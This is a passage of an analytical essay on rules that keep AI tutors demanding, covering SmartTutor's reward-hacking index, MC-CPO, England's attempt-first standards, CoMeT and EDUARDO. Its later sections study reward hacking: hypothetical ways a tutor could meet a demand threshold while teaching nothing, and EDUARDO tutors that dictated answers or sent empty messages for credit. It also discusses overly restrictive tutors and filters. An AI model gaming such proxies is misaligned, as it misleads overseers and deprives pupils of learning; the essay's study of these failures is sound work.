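The engagement-trained tutor scores 0.645, the mixed-reward tutor 0.317 and the mastery-trained tutor 0.105. The paper reports that its constraints reduce reward hacking by 68%, from the mixed-reward tutor's 0.317 to 0.102.

Multiplying by reward makes sense because a tutor that breaks the constraints and gains nothing isn't exploiting its reward, but it can hide how badly a tutor behaves. The square-root part of the formula, which measures only violations, is 0.645 for the engagement-trained tutor and 0.606 for the mixed-reward tutor. The mixed-reward tutor broke the constraints almost as much, but its index is half as high because it earned about half the reward.

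The reward totals also don't seem to be comparable. The mastery-trained tutor's total of 47.52 appears to consist of mastery reward alone, because its average gain across the three learner types was about 0.0177 per concept, and 0.0177 × 27 concepts × the multiplier of 100 gives 47.8. The engagement-trained tutor's total of 148.84 consists of engagement reward. Dividing one total by the other therefore compares different quantities, and the result would change if the researchers had chosen a different multiplier for either reward.

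A smaller problem is that the index is supposed to stay between 0 and 1, but some runs must have scored above 1. When calculated separately for each run, the index averaged 0.737 for the engagement-trained tutor, with a standard deviation of 0.615, which is too large for numbers between 0 and 1 with that average. A run can score above 1 because the maximum is an average total, which a single run may exceed.

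The violation rates are easier to interpret than the index, and a developer can report them separately. Someone deciding whether to trust a tutor would want to know which constraint it broke.

### Whether 0.4 is a principled threshold

Olukola and Rahimi call their minimum "principled rather than arbitrary" because it marks the boundary between passive and active engagement in ICAP. They say moves scoring 0.4 or more require learners to engage actively instead of just receiving information. The lowest-scoring of these is the detailed explanation, so the claim depends on counting a detailed explanation as active engagement.

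ICAP's definitions don't support this. *The ICAP Framework* (Chi and Wylie, 2014) counts a learner as active only if they do something physical with the material, such as copying out steps of a solution. Reading a longer explanation is still passive. The researchers' label for this move, "active reception", combines two terms that ICAP keeps separate.

The 0.5 assigned to examples has the same weakness. A learner who explains why each line of a program works is being constructive, while one who only reads it is not.

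Chi and Wylie also treat the teaching task and the learner's mode of engagement as independent, since students can do very different things with the same text. If a tutor's move doesn't determine the learner's mode, no fixed score for the move can mark the boundary between modes. At most, the score can reflect what a move usually leads learners to do, and nobody has collected evidence of this for these eight moves.

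Suppose a designer accepts ICAP's definition and gives detailed explanations the same 0.2 as simple ones. The mastery-trained tutor, which used them for 40.2% of its moves, would see its average demand fall by

0.402 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.080,

from 0.393 to 0.313. The constrained tutor used them for 13.5% of its moves, so its average would fall from 0.433 to about 0.406. Alternatively, the designer could leave the scores alone and raise the minimum to 0.5, the lowest score among the remaining moves that the researchers consider active. Neither of the two tutors has an average that high.

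Even if the boundary were correct for single moves, that wouldn't justify using the same number for an average of ten moves. The researchers say their scores only put the moves in order, but the rule averages the scores as if the distances between them were known. An average of 0.4 also doesn't mean the learner was active throughout, because a few demanding moves can make up for several that demand nothing.

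The threshold for progress has a more modest justification. The researchers first tried 0.02, but every tutor failed it every time. They then set it at 0.0023, the 25th percentile of the mastery-trained tutor's progress, so that this tutor would pass about three quarters of the time. This threshold is openly based on a reference system, the mastery-trained tutor, whereas the 0.4 threshold appears to rest on a theory of learning that doesn't supply that number.

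### Lowering the scores by a fifth

If the scores are partly guesswork, a good rule should give similar verdicts when the scores change slightly. To test this, the researchers raised and lowered the six middle scores by 20%, left encouragement at 0 and challenges at 1, and reapplied the rule to the same recorded sessions.

The constrained tutor's average shows why this matters. Its original value comes from multiplying each move's share by its score. Examples and assessments both score 0.5 and together made up 29.3% of its moves, so the six middle moves contribute

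0.122 × 0.2 + 0.142 × 0.3 + 0.135 × 0.4 + 0.293 × 0.5 + 0.100 × 0.8 = 0.3475.

Challenges made up another 8.6% and add 0.086, for a total of 0.4335. Lowering the middle scores by a fifth gives

0.8 × 0.3475 + 0.086 = 0.364.

The tutor has made the same moves, but its average is now below the minimum and its violation rate rises from 6.0% to 74.4%. (The main results give 5.8% for the original scores.) Raising the scores by 20% instead lifts the average to 0.503 and cuts the violation rate to 0.5%.

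| Demand scores | Constrained tutor's average | Constrained tutor's violations | Mastery-trained tutor's violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowered by 20% | 0.364 | 74.4% | 81.6% |
| Original | 0.433 | 6.0% | 39.1% |
| Raised by 20% | 0.503 | 0.5% | 29.1% |

A change of 0.07 in the average has this effect because the constrained tutor's original average was only 0.033 above the minimum, and the rule counts a group of moves averaging 0.39 as a violation just as it does one averaging 0.1. A tutor trained with the lower scores might have learned to set more exercises, so the 74.4% doesn't predict how such a tutor would behave. But it does mean that the 5.8% violation rate depends on scores that the researchers can't determine to within a fifth.

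Olukola and Rahimi focus on whether the tutors stay in the same order on the severity index. The engagement-trained tutor is the worst and the mixed-reward tutor the second worst in every version, but the constrained and mastery-trained tutors swap places with lower scores. Olukola and Rahimi write that the mastery-trained tutor is then ahead by 0.004, but the figures in their table are 0.175 and 0.202, a gap of 0.027.

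This swap shows the index's main weakness. The mastery-trained tutor fell below the minimum more often than the constrained one (81.6% against 74.4%), yet it received the better score. Changing the demand scores doesn't affect the other two violation rates, where the constrained tutor does clearly better on progress and only slightly worse on the balance between engagement and mastery. The mastery-trained tutor scores better because the index multiplies its violations by a smaller reward total, which is measured in different units.

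A separate test varied the minimum from 0.30 to 0.50 and the number of moves in each average from 5 to 20. According to the paper's text, the constrained tutor has a lower index than the mastery-trained one in all 12 combinations with a minimum of 0.40 or less, but the table shows this in only 11. The exception is a minimum of 0.40 averaged over five moves, where the constrained tutor scores 0.122 and the mastery-trained tutor scores 0.115.

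One miscounted case matters less than the eight combinations with a minimum of 0.45 or 0.50, where the mastery-trained tutor always has the lower index. The constrained tutor therefore wins 11 of the 20 combinations and loses nine. Its lead at the original settings is also small, and in the run-by-run comparison it could be due to chance (0.095 against 0.117, p = 0.072).

As with the altered scores, the researchers applied new rules to old sessions. They acknowledge that they would have to retrain the constrained tutor to learn how it would respond to a higher minimum. The test does show that the engagement-trained tutor looks bad under any of these rules, a useful finding that does not depend on setting the minimum at 0.4.

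### MC-CPO, a minimum built into training

SmartTutor filters moves as the tutor makes them. The same researchers later developed an algorithm called MC-CPO, short for mastery-conditioned constrained policy optimisation, which builds most of the constraints into training. It still bans topics whose prerequisites the learner hasn't mastered. For the other three constraints, it measures violations and sets a limit on each.

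During training, the tutor tries to maximise

engagement − the sum of [price × (cost − limit)] for the three constraints.

The penalty weight on a constraint rises whenever the measured quantity is over its limit and falls, though never below zero, when the quantity is under it. If the tutor demands too little of learners, for example, the penalty for low-demand moves grows steadily until the tutor scores better by avoiding them. Engineers use this method for many kinds of constrained problem. It is useful here because training adjusts the penalty, so nobody has to guess the right one in advance.

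A tiny simulation illustrates the case for training with limits rather than adding a filter afterwards. The tutor can choose an empty move, which teaches nothing and earns 1 unit of engagement, or a useful move, which earns 0.6. A tutor trained without limits learns to choose the empty move almost every time. If a filter then bans that move, the tutor earns almost nothing because it never learned to choose the useful one. A tutor trained with limits, using MC-CPO, learns the useful move and earns 0.6.

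The contrast comes partly from the researchers' assumption that the filter can't redirect the tutor to a move it had learned to avoid. A designer could write a filter that does. In a longer simulation with five concepts, MC-CPO earned more than the filtered tutor (3.54 against 2.94) but still chose the empty move about 30% of the time, which the filtered tutor never did. A developer who needs a firm minimum would therefore still want a filter, perhaps on a tutor also trained with the limits.

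### Limits relative to an unconstrained tutor

MC-CPO doesn't use the fixed minimum of 0.4 in its larger simulations. The researchers first train a tutor with no limits and measure its costs. They then set each limit as a fraction of that tutor's cost:

limit = chosen fraction × unconstrained tutor's cost.

A limit counts as met if the cost is no more than 10% above it. Suppose an unconstrained tutor has a demand cost of 20 and the chosen fraction is 0.6. The limit is 12, and a cost of up to 13.2 passes. If the unconstrained tutor's cost were 40 instead, the limit would be 24, and a cost of up to 26.4 would pass. A tutor could then pass while demanding less of learners than the unconstrained tutor with a cost of 20.

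In a simulation with 15 concepts, MC-CPO cut the demand cost by 49%, from 19.02 to 9.69, while engagement fell by only 5.5%. The cost for lack of progress barely changed, from 0.917 to 0.871, but the researchers counted the limit on it as met. With the 10% tolerance, that limit must therefore have allowed at least 95% of the unconstrained tutor's cost, so a tutor could meet it by doing 5% better than one trained without regard to progress.

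With 25 concepts, eight of the ten MC-CPO runs met all three limits, and the other two narrowly missed the limit on demand. None of the comparison tutors met any limit, but they were weak baselines. In the 15-concept simulation, the filtered tutor faced the same restrictions during testing as the supposedly unconstrained one, so their results had to be identical. A tutor with penalties added to its reward also matched the unconstrained tutor on every reported figure. The researchers checked that the penalties were active, but because they changed none of these figures, the comparison gives little evidence about penalties large enough to affect the results.

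The algorithm's results look less convincing on data from real platforms, where few runs met all the limits. The researchers report that MC-CPO raised mastery gains by 18.3% on data from Junyi Academy, the Taiwanese learning site, and by 54.0% on XES3G5M, a set of records from a Chinese mathematics platform. But the demand cost on the Junyi data didn't change, so the 18.3% increase can't have come from asking more of learners.

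The XES3G5M result has a different problem. The unconstrained tutor's figures match those from the purely simulated environment, which would be unlikely if the platform's records had much influence on the test. The records also can't be used to calculate how demanding a tutor's moves are. According to *Advancing Personalized Learning Analysis* (2025), they consist of more than 5.5 million answers, each with the question, the concepts it covers, whether the student was right, and the time. They don't show whether anyone encouraged the student, gave a hint or explained a step, so any figure for demand on this platform must come from assumptions the researchers added.

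Even perfect records of past lessons couldn't show directly how the same students would have responded to MC-CPO, because it was never used to teach them. The gains of 18.3% and 54.0% are for modelled learners, as in the earlier simulation. The researchers say their models leave out the differences between real learners and any long-term effects.

They also state that meeting a relative limit makes a tutor safer than the unconstrained one by design, but how safe depends on how bad the unconstrained tutor was. They defend the method as a consistent way to compare algorithms across artificial environments, where any absolute number would be a guess. For real tutoring systems, they recommend limits based on knowledge of the subject and on teaching standards or a school's policy, for example requiring measurable progress in a specified share of lesson segments. A developer would still have to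 choose the share, which the researchers leave to future studies.

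## Writing the rule for a tutor that converses

SmartTutor's numerical minimum depended on a fixed list of scored moves, which a conversational tutor doesn't have. Automatic ratings of new messages are too inconsistent to support a precise number, so developers usually write the rule in words. Most choose an attempt-first rule, which forbids a full solution until the learner has tried the problem. Developers can give this rule to the model as an instruction, and teachers can read and dispute it. But someone still has to decide what counts as trying and what the tutor should do when the learner tries and fails.

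Some developers instead limit how much students can use the tutor. *AI literacy over tool design* (2026) describes a master's course in data analysis in which 16 students had an AI coach that allowed 25 hints and 15 minutes of use per session. They also had to label any code that came from AI and write a short reflection at the end. The hint and time limits are easy to enforce because software only has to count. But they don't set a minimum demand, because a single hint can contain the whole solution.

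### England's attempt-first rule

England has an attempt-first rule for AI products in schools and colleges. It is part of *Generative AI*, a set of product safety standards that the Department for Education first published in January 2025. The department added a section on cognitive development on 19 January 2026. The original standards set outcomes and let developers choose how to reach them. The new section describes in much more detail how a tutor should behave.

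By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. The department expects it to do the following instead:

- Start with hints or partial steps, and add detail gradually.
- Ask for the learner's input before answering or explaining. The learner might try a first step, explain what they understand so far, or answer a question about one part of the problem.
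- Show a full solution only after a "genuine learner attempt".
- Create friction, or require a teacher's approval, before a learner can switch to a mode where full solutions are easier to get, such as a writing aid.

The department allows exceptions only in specific cases, and the one example it gives is the review of prior knowledge.

The product should also detect cognitive offloading and report to teachers how often learners ask it to do their thinking and how much of that thinking it does. Signs of offloading include clicking a button that reveals the solution, pasting text into an answer box, and accepting an automatic suggestion that fills in most of the answer. Developers should publish a plan for monitoring the product's effect on children's development, with outcome measures and review dates.

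### What the standards leave open

The department doesn't define a genuine attempt. A pupil who answers "x = 7" to 3x + 5 = 20 may have worked at the equation or may have guessed so that the tutor would reveal the solution. If the tutor accepts any answer, pupils can satisfy the rule without thinking, but if it insists on a sensible one, it denies help to those who understand least. The standards also don't specify how many attempts or hints should come before the solution, or whether that number should change with age.

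The default ban on complete worked examples is a poor fit for beginners. A developer could make an exception for beginners, but the department's only example of an exception is review, when trying to recall the material is often worthwhile. That example makes more sense if the department means a quick reminder before a new topic, but the text doesn't limit it to that.

Reports of offloading will be hard to compare because the standards set no unit for measuring it. One company might count full solutions and another words. Pasted text is an ambiguous sign of offloading, since a pupil may have written the answer in another program. The department seems to recognise that developers need more help. The University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* invites people to send in imagined products and conversations that illustrate the standards, for an online resource the university is developing with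 the department.

The standards are guidance and apply only in England. The Education Secretary claimed in the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit* that they "prevent AI acting as a substitute for cognitive development". That depends on companies following them, and ministers have described the obligation in different ways. In April 2026, Olivia Bailey called them expectations that products "should meet" (*Primary Education*). Another government answer called them safeguards that developers "must meet" (Parallel Parliament's *Schools*). The guidance sets no penalty. Seven of its sections, including those on privacy and security, list laws or official requirements that the standards could help people comply with, but the section on cognitive development lists none. Schools can still use the standards to decide what to buy, which gives suppliers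 a commercial reason to comply.

### Separating the work from the decisions

An attempt-first rule tends to treat help and thinking as opposites, so the tutor protects thinking by doing less. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, argue that this confuses how much of the work the tutor does with what the learner has to decide, explain or judge before help arrives. A tutor can do more or less of the work as needed while leaving the decisions to the learner.

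They built this idea into CoMeT, a tutor for short programming tasks. One task is to write a bus-fare calculator, and the learner has to decide details such as whether a surcharge applies before or after a discount. Suppose a $2.00 fare has a 20% surcharge and a $0.50 discount. The passenger pays 2.00 × 1.2 − 0.50 = $1.90 if the surcharge comes first, and (2.00 − 0.50) × 1.2 = $1.80 if the discount comes first. A tutor that writes the program on request makes this choice for the learner, who may not notice it. CoMeT asks the learner about it first, and can then write the code.

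When a learner is stuck on a decision, or asks CoMeT to make it, the tutor climbs a ladder of support:

1. It names the decision and points to where the learner can find the answer.
2. It asks again, with a specific hint.
3. It works through a smaller problem with the same structure and asks the learner to apply the reasoning.
4. It makes that one decision itself, explains why, and carries on.

Support fades as soon as the learner uses the help, and the next difficulty starts again at the first step. If a question has a simple answer, CoMeT gives it and the learner stays at the same step. CoMeT yields if the learner says they are giving up, or after a set number of rounds, with one round fewer if the learner seems distressed.

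The hard part is recognising when a learner has used the help. CoMeT first looks for patterns the researchers wrote in advance. If none match, it asks a language model for a one-word judgement, and if that is unclear, it counts a long enough message as success. This last test is lenient, since a learner can write a long message about the wrong thing.

Hou and colleagues examined 515 occasions when CoMeT reduced its support. Only 282 followed an answer to the tutor's question. In the other cases, the learner had most often pasted in a plan or program. The researchers then measured the share of decisions still open at that point that CoMeT later had to make itself. It was 28.8% when the learner's message had addressed the decision and 40.3% when it hadn't, though the second figure covers only 72 decisions. The amount of detail didn't seem to matter. The share was 30.3% after a full explanation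 and 20.4% after a bare claim to have finished. They conclude that a tutor should check whether the message is about the right decision, however short it is.

This could help define a genuine attempt, but it isn't enough. The researchers counted asking the tutor to decide as addressing the decision, though a teacher wouldn't call that an attempt. The figure after learners merely said they had finished may also be low because they moved on without asking for more help, whether or not they understood.

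### Three tutors compared

Hou and colleagues compared CoMeT with two simpler tutors that ran on the same language model. One answered questions and wrote code on request. The other only asked questions, except that it had the same emergency exit as CoMeT. The researchers recruited adults through social media and gave them three Python tasks, each with a different tutor, varying the order of the tutors. Of the 162 people who began, 131 completed all three tasks.

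| | Answers on request | Only asks | CoMeT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort spent on the approach (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.27 | 3.28 |
| Frustration (1 to 5) | 2.02 | 2.73 | 2.44 |
| Sessions where the learner asked the tutor to build something | 51.1% | 23.7% | 50.4% |
| Sessions where the tutor put its own work into the learner's plan or program | 23.7% | 9.2% | 48.1% |
| Sessions where the tutor surrendered the full answer | 59.5% | 16.0% | 6.1% |

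Learners reported putting as much effort into the approach with CoMeT as with the tutor that only asked questions, even though CoMeT did far more of the work. This supports the claim that a tutor can help a good deal without leaving the learner less to think about. Learners also found CoMeT less frustrating, but the evidence for this is less clear than the table suggests. When they had to name the most frustrating of the three, 40 chose CoMeT and 40 chose the tutor that only asked questions. The sample also leaves out people who gave up before finishing all three tasks, who may have been the most frustrated.

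The figures for surrendering the full answer don't measure the same event for every tutor. For the tutor that answered on request, the researchers counted sessions in which it produced a complete program. For the other two, they counted sessions in which the emergency exit opened. CoMeT wrote about as many complete programs in the chat as the tutor that answered on request, an average of 0.89 per session against 0.84. It could also hand over decisions one at a time without opening the emergency exit. So the 6.1% means that few learners reached the point of giving up with CoMeT, not that 94% wrote the program themselves.

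The table also shows why the English standards rightly call for two figures on offloading. Learners asked CoMeT to build something as often as they asked the tutor that answered on request, so a report of requests alone would make the two tutors look the same.

The study didn't measure learning. Everyone in the sample had a working program by the end, and nobody took a later test without the tutor. Learners said they understood their solutions better with CoMeT than with the tutor that only asked questions (3.66 against 3.40), but such self-assessments are unreliable. Hou and colleagues recommend a longer study with a delayed test and a new kind of problem.

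### Making the tutor keep to the rule

The easiest way to enforce a rule is to put it in the tutor's instructions. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) tested three sets of instructions on 150 moments when chemistry students had got stuck. With basic instructions, the tutor gave the answer directly in 50.7% of its replies. When the instructions banned direct answers, it asked a follow-up question every time. With fuller guidance on how to coach, its replies varied with the situation.

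A ban can therefore work and still produce poor teaching. The researchers also studied 1,260 real sessions with the fully guided tutor, which was instructed to give more specific hints after mistakes. The odds of a correct next reply fell by 12.7% with each further turn that a student stayed stuck. Questions helped most when a student first got stuck. After a planned question failed, students recovered on the next turn 28.1% of the time if the tutor repeated the question and 39.8% of the time if it addressed their mistake. The researchers did not randomly assign these replies, so the mistakes the tutor addressed may have been easier to fix. A correct next reply also does not prove that a student learned. But the pattern fits the earlier evidence on wheel-spinning and suggests that a rule should specify what the tutor does next as well as what it withholds.

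For an equation, the instruction might read: "Ask for the next step. If the pupil gets it wrong, respond to the mistake. After three failed attempts at a step, show it, let the pupil finish, and then set a new equation that needs the same step." Three is a guess, as it is in CoMeT, and a developer should test other numbers.

The failures that Hazra and colleagues found in long dialogues suggest that a language model may lose count or give in when a learner insists. CoMeT reduces these risks by keeping count in ordinary software, which sends the model only the instructions for the current step of the ladder. The model's replies could still reveal too much within a step.

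Training can make a model less likely to give answers away, as Macina and colleagues tried to do with their pass-or-fail gate. But training costs more than writing an instruction, and a school can't easily inspect or change the result.

The strictest option is to check each reply before the learner sees it. Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built such a check and ran it on 599 replies from Google's Gemini 3.5. If a reply seems to reveal too much, the software replaces it with a standard message. Three other language models then judged whether each message gave away the answer or a decisive step. Without the check, most of the judges objected to 181 replies. With the strictest version, they objected to none, but the software had replaced 581 of the 599 replies, and the judges rated the results as less helpful.

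A separate Gemini 2.5 model, with only a tutoring prompt and no check, gave away too much in 19 of 599 replies. Google had built its research on teaching into that model, so the prompt, the training or some other difference between the models could explain the result. The result still suggests that a developer should improve the tutor before adding a filter that rewrites nearly everything.

Checks can also miss answers. Kadir's simpler checker, which compared replies with the known solution, caught none of 100 disguised answers in a new test. A language model used as a checker caught 83. In a further test with 480 attempts to extract answers, the two together cut leaks from 42 to 8. The judges were all Gemini models, and they may have missed some of the same leaks as the checker. A check is most useful as a backstop for clear violations, such as a complete solution, while good instructions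 guide the tutor's everyday replies.

### Learners who avoid the rule

Learners found ways around the rules of tutoring software long before chatbots. Many older systems gave a series of hints that ended with the answer, and some students clicked through the hints without reading them. Researchers call this hint abuse. It is a form of "gaming the system", which means using the software's regular behaviour to get correct answers without thinking about the material.

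In *Off-Task Behavior in the Cognitive Tutor Classroom* (2004), Baker, Corbett and colleagues observed 70 pupils aged about 12 to 14 using a mathematics tutor. Pupils spent only 3% of their time gaming the system, but 24% of them did it at least once. On a test afterwards, the eight who did it most scored 44%, while those never seen doing it scored 78%. Much of that gap reflects what pupils knew beforehand. Among pupils who started with similarly low scores, those never seen gaming the system averaged 68%. With so few pupils, the remaining 24-point gap could be chance, but *Understanding Gaming the System by Analyzing Self-Regulated Learning in Think-Aloud Protocols* (2026) reports that other studies have repeatedly linked gaming with poorer learning.

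CoMeT's ladder and the gradual hints in the English standards allow the same behaviour. If a learner sends three empty replies, CoMeT makes the decision for them. Designers of older tutors added delays between hints or removed the final answer, but Baker and colleagues warned that this could start an "arms race" with students and make help worse for the majority who use it properly. They suggested responding only to the students who game the system. Baker recalls in *Gaming the System* that students typically start again as soon as the teacher walks away, so a teacher's reprimand may not be enough.

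Many learners will switch the rule off if the tutor lets them. Kapoor, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Student Behaviors and Motivations using AI TAs with Optional Guardrails*, gave 885 programming students an assistant that withheld code and a "See Solution" button that lifted the restriction. Half used the button at least once, and 14% used it on all three problems. Students who used it every time averaged 66 on supervised exams, compared with 73 for those who never used it. This doesn't show that the button lowered their marks, because weaker students may have needed more help.

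Some students pressed the button because they were stuck or wanted to check their work. Others were short of time or curious, and some admitted to laziness. One wrote, "don't give us the option to be lazy." Many who didn't press it said they wanted to work the problem out themselves or that using it felt like cheating. The 50% probably overstates how many students would reject a good tutor. The teachers had told students they could use the button, the task was worth only 0.1% of the course grade, and the restricted assistant couldn't see the problem while the unrestricted one could.

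Learners can also ignore the tutor. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year study of Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor, in 18 Tennessee middle schools, with Khanmigo set to coach rather than give answers. Although 96% of students tried it, the typical student sent it a message on only a third of practice days, and in 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Chalkbeat reports that many messages were off-topic or tried to get Khanmigo to reveal the answer. Students gained 0.06 to 0.08 SD over a school year, about the same as from Khan Academy practice without AI.

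In its listing for a newspaper column on the trial, EdWorkingPapers describes the finding as students largely abandoning the tutor when it withheld answers. The trial can't show that this was the reason, because every student assigned to Khanmigo had the coaching version. Low use isn't limited to tutors that withhold answers. In Chalkbeat's *Research on AI tutoring ran into a problem* (2026), the researcher behind a study of a literacy tutor for young children explains that the children never used it enough to show whether it worked.

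The way a tutor withholds answers affects how learners see it. Eastwood, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *Guardrails or Roadblocks?*, randomly assigned 132 programming students to four assistants, none of which was supposed to give complete solutions. Two gave short explanations and two only asked questions. One of each kind could see the problem and the student's code. Students rated the questioning assistant that could see their code least helpful for finishing the tasks, at 3.53 out of 5, compared with 4.12 to 4.27 for the others. Students may find it especially annoying to get only questions from an assistant that can see what is wrong. Of those given that assistant, 23% turned to another chatbot, compared with 9% to 15% in the other groups, though this difference could be due to chance.

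Some learners do well with questions alone. In *When AI only asks*, Westbye (2026) examined how 17 Norwegian pupils planned a text about their home town with a chatbot that asked one question at a time and refused to write for them. Some developed their ideas steadily, while others gave minimal replies or kept resisting. Pupils often said more when asked about memories and sensory details, and abstract questions worked mainly when they built on such details.

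A tutor can therefore follow a rule against full solutions without answering every question with another question. Short explanations can also leave the problem for the learner to finish, and they give learners less reason to go elsewhere.

### Adults, disabled learners and preparation for work

Many adults who ask a chatbot for an answer aren't trying to learn. Someone who needs a formula for a budget may not want to practise algebra, and requiring an attempt treats them like a child. The simplest solution is to apply the rule only where someone has chosen to learn, by taking a course or turning on a study mode. The English standards already apply only to educational products. An adult who has chosen to learn may still want an answer when tired or busy, as Kapoor's students did. A tutor could let adults set the rule at the start of a session and ask them to confirm before they lift it. They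 would still have the choice, but would be less likely to abandon the rule on impulse.

A rule can also penalise disabled learners for the way they communicate. A pupil who finds typing difficult may dictate an answer elsewhere and paste it in, or rely on software that completes sentences. The English standards treat both pasting and accepting long suggestions as signs of offloading, and their section on cognitive development doesn't mention disability. When writing isn't the skill being taught, a tutor should accept an attempt in speech, pictures or a choice between options, because the pupil still has to do the thinking.

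Some pupils will also need a complete answer at times. Kadir's system can release one if a teacher, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy authorises it for that problem. A learner can't get the exemption just by claiming to have permission, so a pupil without a formal plan would depend on a teacher noticing the need. Kadir tested whether the system leaked answers, so the results don't show how well the exemption would serve disabled pupils.

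The objection about work is that people increasingly do their jobs with unrestricted AI, so students should practise with the same tools. Hou and colleagues accept much of this. They argue that programming courses should now teach people to decide what a program must do, break the problem into parts, and judge whether the result is right. CoMeT lets learners practise the first two skills while the tutor writes much of the code.

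The rule works only if it protects the skill the exercise is meant to teach. If a beginner is learning to write a loop, a tutor that writes the loop has done the exercise for them, even if the beginner made every decision about bus fares. Later in the course, the same student might use an unrestricted assistant on a project meant to teach them to specify a program and find the assistant's mistakes. Teachers can set different rules for the two assignments if the tutor lets them choose which steps the student must do.

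## Checking whether the tutor games the rule

A minimum-demand rule measures a proxy for learning, and that proxy may become less reliable if a developer trains a tutor under the rule. Goodhart's law, which the economist Charles Goodhart described in 1975, holds that a measure tends to become unreliable once it becomes a target. A tutor can game the rule without any intention to cheat, because training strengthens whatever earns the most reward. Training will therefore tend to find any behaviour that satisfies the rule and earns a high reward, even if it teaches nothing.

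In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if it ranks any two behaviours in the opposite order from the true goal. In their example, a family wants three rooms cleaned and values each equally, but rewards its robot only for the attic. Cleaning only the attic then scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, although the family would prefer to have those two cleaned. The researchers prove that if a program can choose its actions with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviours exactly as the true goal does or gives them all the same score.

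This definition is strict, because one bad pair of behaviours is enough, even if training never reaches it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a looser definition that fits tutoring better. It defines a proxy as a measure that correlates with the true goal under some ordinary pattern of behaviour, and hacking as a trained program doing well on the proxy but badly on the goal. Among human tutors, for example, demanding questions may usually accompany learning, but that is weak evidence that they will for a program that has searched for the easiest way to score well on cognitive demand.

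### Three ways to average 0.4

Such gaps are easy to find in Olukola and Rahimi's simulation because the minimum of 0.4 applies to an average over ten moves with fixed scores. The three examples below come from arithmetic, and nobody has reported a tutor doing exactly these things.

A tutor could pass by giving ten detailed explanations in a row, since each scores 0.4 and the average is therefore 0.4. The pupil would only have to read. An extra check could require that, in at least three of the ten moves, the pupil write something the tutor hasn't already written. But the tutor could work through an equation as far as 3x = 15 and then ask what 15 divided by 3 is. The pupil's answer, 5, would count as new even though the tutor had done the algebra.

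A tutor could also set four challenges and fill the other six moves with empty encouragement:

(4 × 1.0 + 6 × 0) / 10 = 0.4.

The rule allows at most six encouragements in any ten moves, so training that rewards engagement would push the tutor towards this mixture. If a developer capped encouragements at two in ten moves, the tutor could still average 0.4 with two encouragements, five simple explanations at 0.2 and three challenges. The cap would replace some of the encouragement with easy reading and reduce the challenges from four to three.

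Finally, the tutor could set hard exercises on concepts the pupil has already mastered, a gap that Olukola and Rahimi point out. Ten such exercises would average 0.8, twice the minimum. The developer could count an exercise only if the system's mastery estimate for that concept is still low, and require the estimate to rise. But the tutor could then show each step just before asking for it, so the pupil would answer correctly and the system would record progress if it ignores the help. Requiring low but rising estimates would also discourage reviewing old material after a few weeks, which is among the best-supported ways to practise. Exempting concepts the pupil hasn't practised for a fortnight would allow review again, but the tutor could fill whole lessons with it.

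Extra checks are still worthwhile if the new gap does less harm than the old one, but the developer has to look for the new gap. One way is to train a test version of the tutor to satisfy the rule while teaching as little as possible, then have teachers read its conversations.

### EDUARDO's test of learning

A developer can instead try to reward learning directly. Macina and colleagues did this with EDUARDO, their method for training conversational mathematics tutors on a simulated student. The student is a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, which is not told to act confused, so its mistakes are genuine.

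Each problem has a variant with different numbers or a different story. One problem asks for the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, and its variant asks the same about 34,034. The student first tries the variant 16 times without help. The tutor, which never sees the variant, then discusses the original problem with the student. Afterwards the student tries the variant another 16 times. It can reread its own messages from the conversation, but the word "hidden" replaces each of the tutor's. If the student has improved, its gain is

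(success rate after − success rate before) / (1 − success rate before).

If it solved the variant 4 times out of 16 before the conversation and 10 times out of 16 afterwards, the gain is (0.625 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.5. The tutor's reward is this gain, minus a deduction if its messages or private reasoning run too long.

The tutor earns the reward only if the conversation also meets two pass-or-fail conditions. The first forbids handing over the solution. It also forbids naming the key method before the student has made an attempt, even in a question, so "what do you get when you factor out x?" can fail. The second forbids saying anything false or leaving the student's mistakes uncorrected. A conversation that fails either condition earns −0.2.

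To see what each part contributed, the researchers retrained their smallest tutor without it.

| Version of the training | Student's average gain | Conversations with a handover |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% |
| Without the two conditions | 0.23 | 61% |
| Testing on the original problem | 0.23 | 47% |
| Leaving the tutor's words visible | 0.24 | 13% |

The 13% in the last row is misleading. More than a quarter of that tutor's messages were empty because it had used up its word allowance on private reasoning, and 40% of its conversations were cut short. An empty message can't hand anything over, so a developer who looked only at handovers would give the top rank to a tutor that never replied.

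### Why handovers survived

Without the two conditions, handovers doubled because the tutor incurred no penalty for them. According to Macina and colleagues, the simulated student reaches a gain of about 0.24 whether it constructs the answer or copies it.

Training compares 16 conversations about the same problem and makes the tutor's behaviour in the better ones more likely. If conversations with and without a handover both earn about 0.24, training favours neither, and the tutor keeps the habit of answering that language models start with. The no-handover condition lowers the reward for a detected handover by 0.44, to −0.2, so training favours conversations where none is detected.

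Handovers may still harm people despite the equal gains, because much of the simulated student's improvement seems to come from its own attempts, whatever the tutor does. Two other tutors that handed over the solution in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14, while the competent tutors produced gains of only 0.19 to 0.29. Developers can't rely on a test that separates tutors so weakly to choose one for pupils.

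The conditions also reduced handovers less than it might appear from the table. In the largest EDUARDO tutor, the rate was 9% both before and after training. The clearest drop, from 98% to 32%, was in a medium-sized tutor. The table compares a single training run of each version, so chance could account for some of the differences.

During development, the tutors also found ways round the test itself. Some told the student the answer and asked the student to repeat it. Hiding the tutor's words doesn't prevent this, because the answer also appears in the student's words. Others sent messages with no content and got credit for what the student worked out alone. The final version of the correctness condition fails a tutor that asks for dictated replies or never engages with the problem. The researchers looked for such behaviour by reading conversations and having a separate model judge how much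 of the work the student had done independently.

The deduction for long messages weights each message by its length to guard against padding. With a simple average across messages, a tutor could deliver a long lecture and reduce the deduction by adding several short replies.

### Why support stopped fading

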